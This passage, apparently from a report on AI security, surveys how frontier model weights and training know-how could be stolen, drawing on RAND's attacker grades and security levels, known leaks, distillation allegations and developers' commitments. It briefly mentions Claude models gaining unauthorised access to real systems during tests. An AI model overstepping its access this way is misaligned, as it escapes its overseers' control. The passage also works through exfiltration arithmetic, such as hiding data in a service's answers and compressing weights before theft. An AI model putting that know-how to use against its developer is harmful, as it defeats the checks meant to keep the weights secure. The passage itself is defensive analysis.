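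RAND's 2024 study of weight security lists 38 routes by which someone could steal a model's weights, and estimates how feasible each would be for five grades of attacker. RAND calls the grades operational capacity, or OC, and defines each by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, kept the same definitions when they extended RAND's study from weights to know-how:

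| Grade | People and time | Budget up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | An individual professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | $1 million | A well-known criminal group, or an insider |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | $10 million | A leading state-backed group |
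| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | A top priority of one of the most capable states |

An insider has far less money and expertise than a criminal group, but may already have access to the files. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. The most capable states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

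RAND sorts the 38 routes into nine categories:

- Running unauthorised code. An attacker exploits a flaw in software that the developer has not updated.
- Misusing existing credentials. An attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password.
- Undermining access controls. The software that decides who may log in has a flaw of its own.
- Avoiding the main security system. Someone finds a less protected copy of the weights on another machine.
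- AI-specific routes. An attacker exploits a flaw in machine-learning software, or trains a new model on the old one's answers.
- Unusual access to data or networks. An eavesdropper intercepts communications or picks up signals that equipment gives off.
- Physical access. An intruder enters a data centre. RAND also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers.
- Supply chain. A product from an outside supplier carries the attacker's code into the company.
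- Human intelligence. A foreign agency bribes or threatens an employee, or gets its own candidate hired.

Attackers usually combine several routes, so strong protection against one category of route may achieve little if another is neglected. RAND included a route if it found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented on the route thought it new but likely, or if several of them said that secret operations had used it.

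The experts then helped RAND score each route from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each grade of attacker. RAND reports 32 interviews in its methods chapter and 31 experts in its conclusion. Fourteen of the 32 interviewees worked for frontier AI companies, and only two specialised in insider threats. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes. The published scores are therefore a rounded impression of the group's opinion, excluding opinions that known attacks contradicted.

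A score of 5 means that one operation would probably complete one useful step towards getting the weights, not that it would probably get them. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security, and that the attacker was the most capable in its grade and willing to bear the cost and risk. A frontier developer should have better defences, but it may face many attempts. If each of twenty independent operations had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 64 percent.

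Eight of the routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. A developer needs to guard against these eight only if it wants to stop states as well as criminals and insiders.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about the three lower grades. They disagreed much more about physical break-ins, suppliers and human spies. They were especially divided over attacks that read secrets from physical traces such as electrical emissions, and over how many undisclosed software flaws the best-resourced states have ready to use. They agreed that insiders were a significant danger and that the feasibility of the AI-specific routes was very uncertain. The disagreement was greatest where governments keep most of the evidence secret, so interviewing more people without access to that evidence would not settle it.

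### The weights known to have leaked

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a copy that anyone could download. In January 2024 a Mistral model also appeared online without the company's permission. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. Citing news reports on these two models, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

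Whoever downloaded the files got complete working models, which the developers could not take back. The downloaders' lead lasted only until July 2023, when Meta published LLaMA's successor for anyone to download.

In both leaks, people outside the company already had the files, so any one of them could publish a copy without breaking into the developer's systems. A developer that puts weights on a customer's premises or with an escrow agent takes the same risk.

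The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it mentioned reports of other breaches. It presumably did not count the leaks of LLaMA and the Mistral model because both began with authorised sharing. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that the two companies' models were vulnerable to such hackers, but it did not report an actual theft.

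The lack of known thefts is fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen a leading closed model and published it, because people would have noticed, as they did with LLaMA, but it is much weaker evidence that no state has a copy. A state that wanted to keep its advantage would not publish the weights, and copying them would leave the developer's file unchanged. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent attackers remain undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

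Suppose each theft had a 20 percent chance of becoming public within a few years. If three independent thefts had taken place, the chance that none had become public would be 0.8³, or about 51 percent. Someone who initially saw a 50 percent chance that a single theft had occurred should lower that estimate only to about 44 percent after hearing of none. The 20 percent is an assumption, and a higher figure would make the lack of public reports more reassuring.

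### Why know-how is harder to keep than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied what they call algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include insights about how to design a model's architecture, select its training data, improve it after its main training, or run it with less computing power.

According to the report, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company whose methods were a year out of date would need about 2.8 times as much computing power to match an up-to-date rival. If the rival spent $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4, the slower company would spend about $220 million.

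Weights fill terabytes, and most employees never need to copy them. But someone may be able to explain a valuable method in a few sentences, and the engineers who use it have to understand it. It may also exist in code, a design document, a slide and several people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism, a central part of today's language models, which is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

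The report lists 44 routes in the same nine categories and describes five levels of protection to match the attacker grades. Most routes come from the study of weights, but six are new. Several of the new ones involve watching or talking to people, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing an expert into a revealing conversation, or learning from a former employee, who still remembers the work after losing access.

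The experts rated several routes as feasible even for OC1 attackers, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and compromised software from suppliers. These routes depend more on the developer's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Participants' top concern was consistently human intelligence, which includes information that employees let slip at a conference or a party. The developer's own AI tools can also cause leaks. A coding assistant that can search the whole codebase may reveal a secret method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

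These ratings come from only 20 experts, who took part in a May 2025 workshop in person or in writing. They answered yes or no to whether each route was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5. A high score therefore shows that many of the experts thought a route feasible, not how often an attack would succeed.

Someone who steals weights has a finished model, but will need another theft or their own research to get a better one. A stolen training method doesn't provide a model, but the thief may be able to use it in every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model using people's ratings of its answers. An outsider who had learned the method before it was published could have made each of their own models more useful.

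That advantage depends on having chips, data and skilled staff. A lone thief without them could still sell the method to a company or state that has them. Stolen weights also contain some of this know-how, since their structure can reveal how the developer designed the model.

Much of this knowledge spreads lawfully as researchers publish papers and change employers. The report takes no position on which insights developers should keep secret, and says it is highly contested whether society benefits from sharing general improvements.

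### Documents and code taken from Google and Microsoft

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on technology for its AI supercomputers. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal account on Google's cloud service, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving the company, he downloaded them to his own computer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit reports more than 1,000, citing a later indictment.

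The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. In one document, the company mentioned experience with Google's platform of ten thousand processors and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that during a trip to China he had an intern use his Google badge to make it seem he was in the office.

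Google's designs were plans for the machinery that trains and runs models. Zhisuan would still have needed chips, a data centre and engineers to build the platform, and then data and training methods to make a model. The designs could have saved a well-funded company a great deal of trial and error. They would have been of little use to a small group that only wanted to run a powerful model, which stolen weights would have let it do.

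In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August. He held that prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the trade-secret offences, more than the usual range of zero to six months. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026) reports that the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him in October.

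Outsiders have also taken code. In March 2022 Microsoft confirmed that a hacking group called Lapsus$ had stolen some of its source code. RAND lists Microsoft and Google among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security.

Stolen training code would mainly help a rival laboratory. The code that connects a model to its users could help someone build a similar product or look for weaknesses in the safety filters. Neither kind would let the thief run the model. Engineers change code constantly, so a stolen copy soon differs from the version in use, but the methods it reveals can stay valuable until other developers discover them.

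### Distillation

A company can reproduce some of a model's abilities without taking any of the developer's files. In a process called distillation, it sends the model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Engineers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student.

The student learns as in ordinary training, with the teacher's answers as its text. If the teacher gives token i probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, the error is L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

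A developer that distils its own model can see the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, while an outsider usually sees only the token the teacher chose. If the teacher would choose one token 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent, the developer can read both figures from a single example, but an outsider can only estimate them from many answers. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can imitate the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion.

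Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil other companies' models in breach of the terms of use.

#### What US agencies allege

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have collected billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Many of the requests went through resellers that hid the requests' origin, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

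The agencies count billions of tokens over millions of requests, so a typical exchange would be around a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Because a single exchange of that length looks like normal use, providers have to look for patterns across accounts, such as subscriptions that are constantly busy day and night.

The data would also be cheap. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $250,000, far less than the tens of millions of dollars that training a frontier model can cost.

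US developers had made similar accusations before. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in 2026, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The practice extends beyond China. Elon Musk admitted in court that his US company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to the same article. OpenAI mentioned this admission when it announced it would stop supplying Cursor.

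DeepSeek had already denied part of the charge. It told reviewers of its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web text it used to train the underlying model could include answers written by other AI models.

#### How much of the ability was copied

The US agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled American models to train R1 and V3. But the models they list include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. Neither could have contributed to the original R1, which appeared in early 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but their advisory does not distinguish between versions.

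The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research. They credit DeepSeek's results at least partly to better methods, including distillation from reasoning models.

Copied text can have a large effect on a model even if it is a tiny share of the training data. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens taken from American models would make up less than 0.1 percent of the total. But developers use far less text in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and follow instructions, so a small collection of excellent answers can matter more there. Developers often use these stages to improve the skills that Moonshot allegedly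 copied, such as software engineering and mathematics.

Kimi K3 is good, but it falls short of its alleged teacher models in some areas. Moonshot says it trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, CBS News reports. The gap was wide in the government tests of computer attacks described earlier. The teacher models' safeguards may have blocked questions about such attacks, leaving few chances to copy those skills, or Moonshot may simply have put less effort into that area.

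Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 is better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects. If that is true, some of its ability must have come from Moonshot's own work or another source, not only from imitating those two models. Only Moonshot could measure how much distillation contributed, because that would require training the same model with and without the copied answers.

#### What distillation cannot copy

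Distillation can copy only the behaviour that a provider lets its customers see. An outsider cannot distil a model that the developer uses only internally, whereas someone who stole its weights would have the whole model. A distilled model also has different weights from the original, so it is not an exact copy that someone could use to find the original's weaknesses or to keep a product's behaviour unchanged.

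The student model belongs to the company that trained it, and the original developer cannot switch it off. If that company publishes the weights, as Moonshot does, anyone can use the abilities the student copied. A developer could therefore protect its own weights perfectly and still lose its lead in the abilities it sells.

The agencies suggest that providers give suspected distillers less useful answers, for example by shortening the displayed reasoning or quietly switching the account to a weaker model. But an honest customer that runs an automated service day and night can look much like a distiller, and if the provider misjudges it, the customer will pay for worse answers without knowing why.

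## Security levels for weights and where developers stand

A developer has to decide which attackers it wants to stop before it can choose its defences, because measures that keep out a lone hacker do little against a state agency that can spend a billion dollars on one operation. In its 2024 study, RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each grade of attacker. Two groups have since begun turning these levels into detailed standards, and in December 2026 the Financial Times reported how far OpenAI and Anthropic had got.

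### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | No number given |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | No number given |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

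Each level includes every measure from the levels below it. RAND chose the measures partly from its feasibility scores for the 38 attack routes. If a route scored above 1 for some grade of attacker, the defences against it belong at the lowest level meant to stop that attacker. The resulting lists are estimates of the minimum, and RAND warns that they are neither a complete standard nor a set of compliance rules. A company could therefore adopt every measure for a level and still lose its weights to an attacker that level is meant to stop.

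A company reaches SL1 largely by using a big cloud provider and ordinary security products properly. The company requires a second proof of identity at login, logs access, updates its software and gives new staff basic training. As an example of the risk that remains, RAND (2024) puts the chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model at less than 20 percent for an amateur and more than 80 percent for the most capable state.

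At SL2, a company keeps its weights on a few servers, never on laptops, and monitors every copy on its network. It stores encryption keys in a dedicated system, requires physical security keys for sensitive access, and pays outsiders to look for flaws. Most of this is standard good practice, but applying it everywhere is difficult, and one forgotten server can defeat the other protections. SL2 is not designed to stop dishonest employees, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

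SL3 addresses the risk of theft by insiders. Authorised staff work with the weights through a small program that offers a few simple operations and makes copying difficult, instead of handling the files directly. Several people must approve each sensitive operation, and security staff monitor it. The company runs an insider programme to look for warning signs among employees, and sets up honeypots, false targets that no honest employee has a reason to open. It also hires an elite outside team, shows it the design and the code, and has it attack the system, sometimes in the role of a dishonest employee. An outsider who has stolen an employee's login has to get past the same defences.

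From SL3 upwards, RAND also specifies how many independent layers an attacker should have to break through. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting through each layer, the chance is 9 percent for two layers, 0.8 percent for four, and less than 0.01 percent for eight. But an attacker with an 80 percent chance at each layer would still get through all eight about 17 percent of the time. Stopping a state therefore takes stronger layers as well as more of them. The layers must also be independent, so the same administrator should not be able to switch off two of them.

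At SL4 the company stops relying on software at the most critical points, because a state agency may know of flaws that nobody else has found. It isolates the machines that store the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave them. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs. Nobody may bring a phone near the machines, and the company occasionally tests its employees' integrity. RAND also wants the company to vet its investors and to put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals.

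At SL5, the company keeps all copies of the weights, except those that serve customers, on a network isolated from the outside world. Everyone who enters works under supervision, and even approved people cannot take out large amounts of data. The company writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source. The model always takes the same time to answer, so that nobody can infer anything about the calculation from the delay. If something breaks, engineers may not connect a device to the isolated network to find the fault.

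RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. The online copies that serve customers are especially hard to protect because, in RAND's view, no combination of off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state.

### What RAND's experts disputed

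The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and argued only about details of SL3. They disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. If either group is right, developers would waste money on SL5. RAND's scale makes sense only if both are wrong, and the public evidence cannot show that they are.

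The experts also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless very few people have access, for example in the low tens. Others replied that cutting access this much was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance per year of stealing the weights or of losing control of their account to someone who will. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 2 percent with 20 such people and about 39 percent with 500. Requiring two people to approve every operation would reduce the risk a great deal. The chance that at least two of the 500 would try to steal the weights or lose control of their accounts in the same year is about 9 percent, and the two would also have to be working for the same attacker.

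In these figures, everyone with access counts as equally able to copy the weights. RAND responds to the dispute by proposing to change the kind of access people get. A researcher who can use the weights only through a program that resists copying poses much less risk than one who can open the files, so a developer with a good interface can let more people work with the model at an acceptable risk.

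Experts disagreed sharply about limiting how fast data can leave the weight servers. Some called it an extremely useful measure that would barely affect legitimate work, while others called it ineffective and very harmful to that work. Experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of confidential computing and of sound basic infrastructure, which lets a security team see and control what happens on the company's systems. But even those who agreed on which measures to include often disagreed about which ones mattered most.

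### From rough lists to standards

Some entries in RAND's 2024 lists, such as "insider threat program", give an auditor little to check. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, replaces the rough list for that level with 262 specific controls that address 31 attack routes RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls for developers to introduce in stages over six to twelve months.

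RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST that many high-security organisations already use. Entries in the catalogue contain blanks. For example, one requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organisation choose which. A standard for a particular purpose fills in these blanks and adds instructions. Auditors who know the catalogue can then check the controls one by one, and a company that already follows it can see what it still has to do.

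In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) use the same catalogue for the top level, SL5. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft contains about forty controls in ten families, far fewer than the 262 for SL3, because it covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and new staff procedures. A complete standard would add many controls from existing government rules.

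#### Two people and a custodian

The draft applies the control on two-person approval to operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them. One of the two people must be a weight custodian, who belongs to the highest of five staff categories. The system itself has to enforce the rule, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone, as the Clipper plan split keys between two agencies.

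Candidates for this category complete a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The company interviews them and their references, and repeats its checks every 13 months. Custodians accept restrictions on their later employment. Only people cleared to this level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

A private company can consult only the sources the law allows, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether adequate vetting requires government involvement.

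#### Code that runs next to the weights

The draft also places the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated sections of a network that is itself cut off from the outside world. Computers in an enclave run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code there interactively, as many researchers normally do.

Outside the enclaves but still within the isolated network, researchers and AI models can run new experimental code without full human review, as long as they run it in confined environments. Experiments that only send questions to the model can therefore proceed fairly quickly. Retraining the model or examining its internal calculations requires direct access to the weights, so that work has to follow the enclaves' stricter rules.

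#### One building for each enclave

Each enclave must be in a single building, with a hardware cap on how fast data can leave it. Larger transfers must be carried on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites, which normally exchange data constantly. They speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange of disks a day.

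The draft's network contains no machines that the public can reach. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and whose best model may be worth more used inside the company than sold. Neither they nor RAND offers a complete SL5 design for a model that millions of people use over the internet.

Security standards for know-how are less advanced than those for weights. RAND published parallel security levels for know-how in 2026, but they describe protections without prescribing them.

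### What developers have promised

Neither standard binds a developer unless the developer adopts it or a law refers to it. The main frontier developers have instead written their own frameworks, which base a model's protection on how dangerous they judge it to be.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced a security standard meant mainly to protect against criminals and other non-state attackers. The company described more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for some access. Its policy at the time committed it to pause development if it could not provide the safeguards that a more capable model required.

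Anthropic dropped that pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 (covered in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*). If it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it will no longer pause. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. If Anthropic's security falls behind what its models require, the public may learn about it from a report, but the company can continue training.

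Google DeepMind tied its 2025 framework to RAND's security levels. It recommended protection in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Google DeepMind recommended these levels for the whole field, arguing that one company's precautions achieve much less if others do not match them.

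The other three were less specific about whom they meant to stop or how. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to meet its own "High" security standard for models whose dangerous capabilities it also rated "High". In its framework, Meta promised to give only a small number of experts access to a model that posed a critical risk, and to protect the model from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which left Meta to judge how much protection was practicable. In August 2025 xAI claimed that its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. This resembles the aim of SL3, but outsiders could not check the claim.

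### What is known about their security

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves or from unnamed people. In 2025 the Financial Times described OpenAI's measures using sources inside the company, according to Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary. OpenAI kept much of its technology on computers disconnected from the internet and other networks. Staff had to scan their fingerprints to enter some rooms. To protect the weights, OpenAI blocked every internet connection it had not specifically approved.

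Some of these measures go beyond what RAND asks for at SL2, but they do not establish that OpenAI had reached a higher level, because an attacker needs only one poorly defended route to the weights.

Anthropic has published more about its own weaknesses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the company's latest risk report to 14 August 2026 and says it covers the period to 15 July. According to newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek article on the newspaper's December findings, Anthropic acknowledged in the report that its safeguards could not fully counter highly sophisticated threats to models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. The safeguards did not cover attacks by people with privileged inside access or state operations that exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that countering such threats would take more investment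 than it had made so far. It also believed that no leading developer had fully reached the necessary level.

rud.is (2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity content, lists the appendix on weight security among the parts that Anthropic changed for this edition. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes another disclosure that matters for weight security. Anthropic has a stronger model that it does not plan to release, and told Axios that it routinely trains many such exploratory versions for internal use. Each of these is another set of weights to protect, and a thief who took one might get abilities that no customer can buy.

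On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Two former US officials, Brianna Rosen and Anne Neuberger, criticised the companies on the record. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Rosen, who worked for the White House National Security Council and has studied how both companies protect their models, said they were "not even fully" at SL3. She considered this well below what a developer needs against a state like China.

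Anthropic's spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company had worked very hard to protect its advanced models and had invested more in recent months. The company called protection against states a national security matter that requires continuing cooperation between industry and governments. OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that protecting its weights was among its highest priorities and that it used several layers of defence, including its own most advanced models. In newmoney's account of the replies, neither company claims to have reached a particular security level.

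Claims from two unnamed people are weak evidence for an exact rating. The published accounts do not state who carried out the assessments, or whether the assessors used RAND's 262 controls or its looser list from 2024. "Just below SL3" could mean that a company lacks three controls or fifty.

Anthropic's own statement, however, supports its rating. SL3 should stop insiders, but Anthropic had written in August that its defences did not cover the most sophisticated of them. Its admission about states also makes it very unlikely that it had reached SL4. The case for OpenAI's rating is weaker because it depends on the two unnamed people and on Rosen's judgement. The accounts give no rating for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

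If the ratings are roughly right, developers have moved more slowly than RAND thought possible. When RAND announced its study in May 2024, it named seven measures that developers should put first:

- concentrating copies of the weights on a few monitored systems
- letting fewer people use them
- hardening the programs through which people reach the weights
- paying outside teams to attack the defences
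- adding redundant layers of security
- running insider programmes
- adopting confidential computing

RAND wrote that none of these was widely in place but that developers could achieve all of them within a year. Most belong to SL3 or below. Two and a half years later, two of the best-funded developers had apparently not quite reached SL3. Either the work is harder than it looked, or they prioritized other work. Either way, RAND's new estimate of six to twelve months to reach SL3 looks optimistic for a company that keeps growing and releasing models in the meantime.

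### What stronger security costs

Developers worry more about losing speed than about the high cost of equipment and guards. Gupta reports that isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access could all slow model development. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, another Greek account of the December report, also lists limits on how staff handle sensitive research data.

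The SL5 draft shows where some of the delay would come from. If testing and signing a piece of code took one working day, a researcher running twenty experiments inside an enclave, each designed using the results of the previous one, would need at least four weeks. With direct access to the weights, the same researcher might finish in a day or two. The delay would be much smaller for projects whose experiments do not depend on each other, because those experiments could be reviewed together.

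Compartments make it harder for colleagues to help each other. OpenAI used them while developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry. Babel reports that project staff had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the project in shared offices. A company may also lose good people to strict vetting. Babel mentions concern about growing xenophobia in American technology companies, which employ many highly qualified people of Asian origin. The SL5 draft would require employees in the top three of its five categories to report foreign contacts, which would most affect people with family abroad.

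RAND expected SL4 to require significantly more sacrifices in productivity, convenience and efficiency than the levels below it. Its experts disagreed most about the measures with the largest effects on productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some doubted these measures were necessary, and estimates of their cost varied widely.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that such security is worth the cost. He wants the United States to treat leading laboratories as strategic national assets, because a rival that stole their work could gain a lasting military and economic advantage. Arnold reports that developers, their lobbyists and some policymakers reply that companies already have strong reasons to act responsibly, and that the country will stay ahead by innovating quickly while export controls hold China back. They are arguing against heavy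 regulation more than against security, but they assume that self-interest will lead companies to spend enough on it.

That assumption is doubtful. Suppose stronger security slowed a developer's research by 10 percent, or about five weeks a year, and lowered the yearly chance of a theft by 20 percentage points. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, a stolen model would put a commercial rival at most four months ahead of what it could download for free. Avoiding a 20 percent chance of losing four months saves about three and a half weeks on average, so on these invented figures the developer would lose more time than it saved.

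The calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, for example by attacking hospitals' computers. Other people would suffer most of that harm, so a company that considers only its own interests will tend to spend too little on preventing it. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that slows down alone may fall behind.

Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also held senior posts at the National Security Agency, concludes that governments should intervene. She told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen puts more weight on help from the US government, including classified threat assessments and expertise that companies cannot get elsewhere.

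Developers do sometimes accept delays. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). But it acted after visible incidents, and a secret theft of weights might not prompt a similar delay.

Waiting for a clear warning is especially risky at the higher levels, because a developer cannot quickly obtain a shielded building or a chip with new security features. Thiergart and colleagues point out that chip designers must include such features before they finalise a design, and that this takes years. The task force therefore asks developers to order the buildings and hardware now and decide later whether to apply the full restrictions. Developers would spend money on these preparations several years before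 the security measures took up much of their researchers' time.

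## Technical barriers to copying weights

An attacker who has broken into a developer's network still has to reach the weights in readable form and get a very large file out before anyone intervenes. Developers can limit how much data leaves the network, let people use the weights without reading them, and keep the weights encrypted except inside the hardware that runs the model. If a theft succeeds, a mark hidden in the weights may show which copy the thief took.

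### Limits on outgoing data

A page of text takes up a few kilobytes, while Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. A developer can therefore limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, so that customers still get their answers but copying the weights is very slow. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has to hide a little of the stolen data in the permitted traffic each day.

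If the attacker needs S gigabytes and can hide the transfer of r gigabytes a day, copying takes T = S/r days. If the developer has probability p of noticing on any given day, the attacker finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and an attacker can secretly copy out 10 gigabytes a day, with a 1 percent chance of being detected each day. Copying all the weights takes 200 days, and the attacker succeeds about 13 percent of the time. If the attacker can first compress the weights to one sixteenth of their size, copying takes 12.5 days and succeeds about 88 percent of the time.

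The cap only slows the theft, so someone still has to find the attacker before it finishes. If p is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, even the full-size theft succeeds about 82 percent of the time. The formula also uses the same p for every day, but an attacker who moves more data is probably easier to notice, and a security team that finds one clue will look for others.

A cap on each server is not enough, because a busy service runs many copies of the model. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 2-terabyte model, that is only 200 megabytes per server. The developer has to cap the total traffic from all its servers. It also has to enforce the cap outside the servers, since an attacker who controls a server can switch off a limit in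 its software, which is why the stricter security levels call for a hardware limit.

How well a cap on outgoing data works depends on what the service sends its customers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much data an attacker could hide in the answers of a large commercial service. Its hypothetical model has 1.8 trillion parameters and fills 3.6 terabytes. On the paper's upper estimates, copying the full file would take about 16 years if the service sent only text, about four months if each user also received one image a day, and about six days if each user received half an hour of speech a day as well. A developer can reduce this risk by generating images and speech on separate machines, so that the machines holding the language model's weights send out only text.

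None of this stops an employee who carries a disk out of the building.

### How far a thief could shrink the file

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the smaller version to work well immediately. A thief can accept a copy that works poorly at first and repair it with further training. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller this could make the stolen file. They compressed two models that originally used 16 bits per parameter, retrained them, and measured their scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing scores about 25 percent.

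| Model | Bits per parameter | Repair training | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 1 billion tokens | 55.5% |
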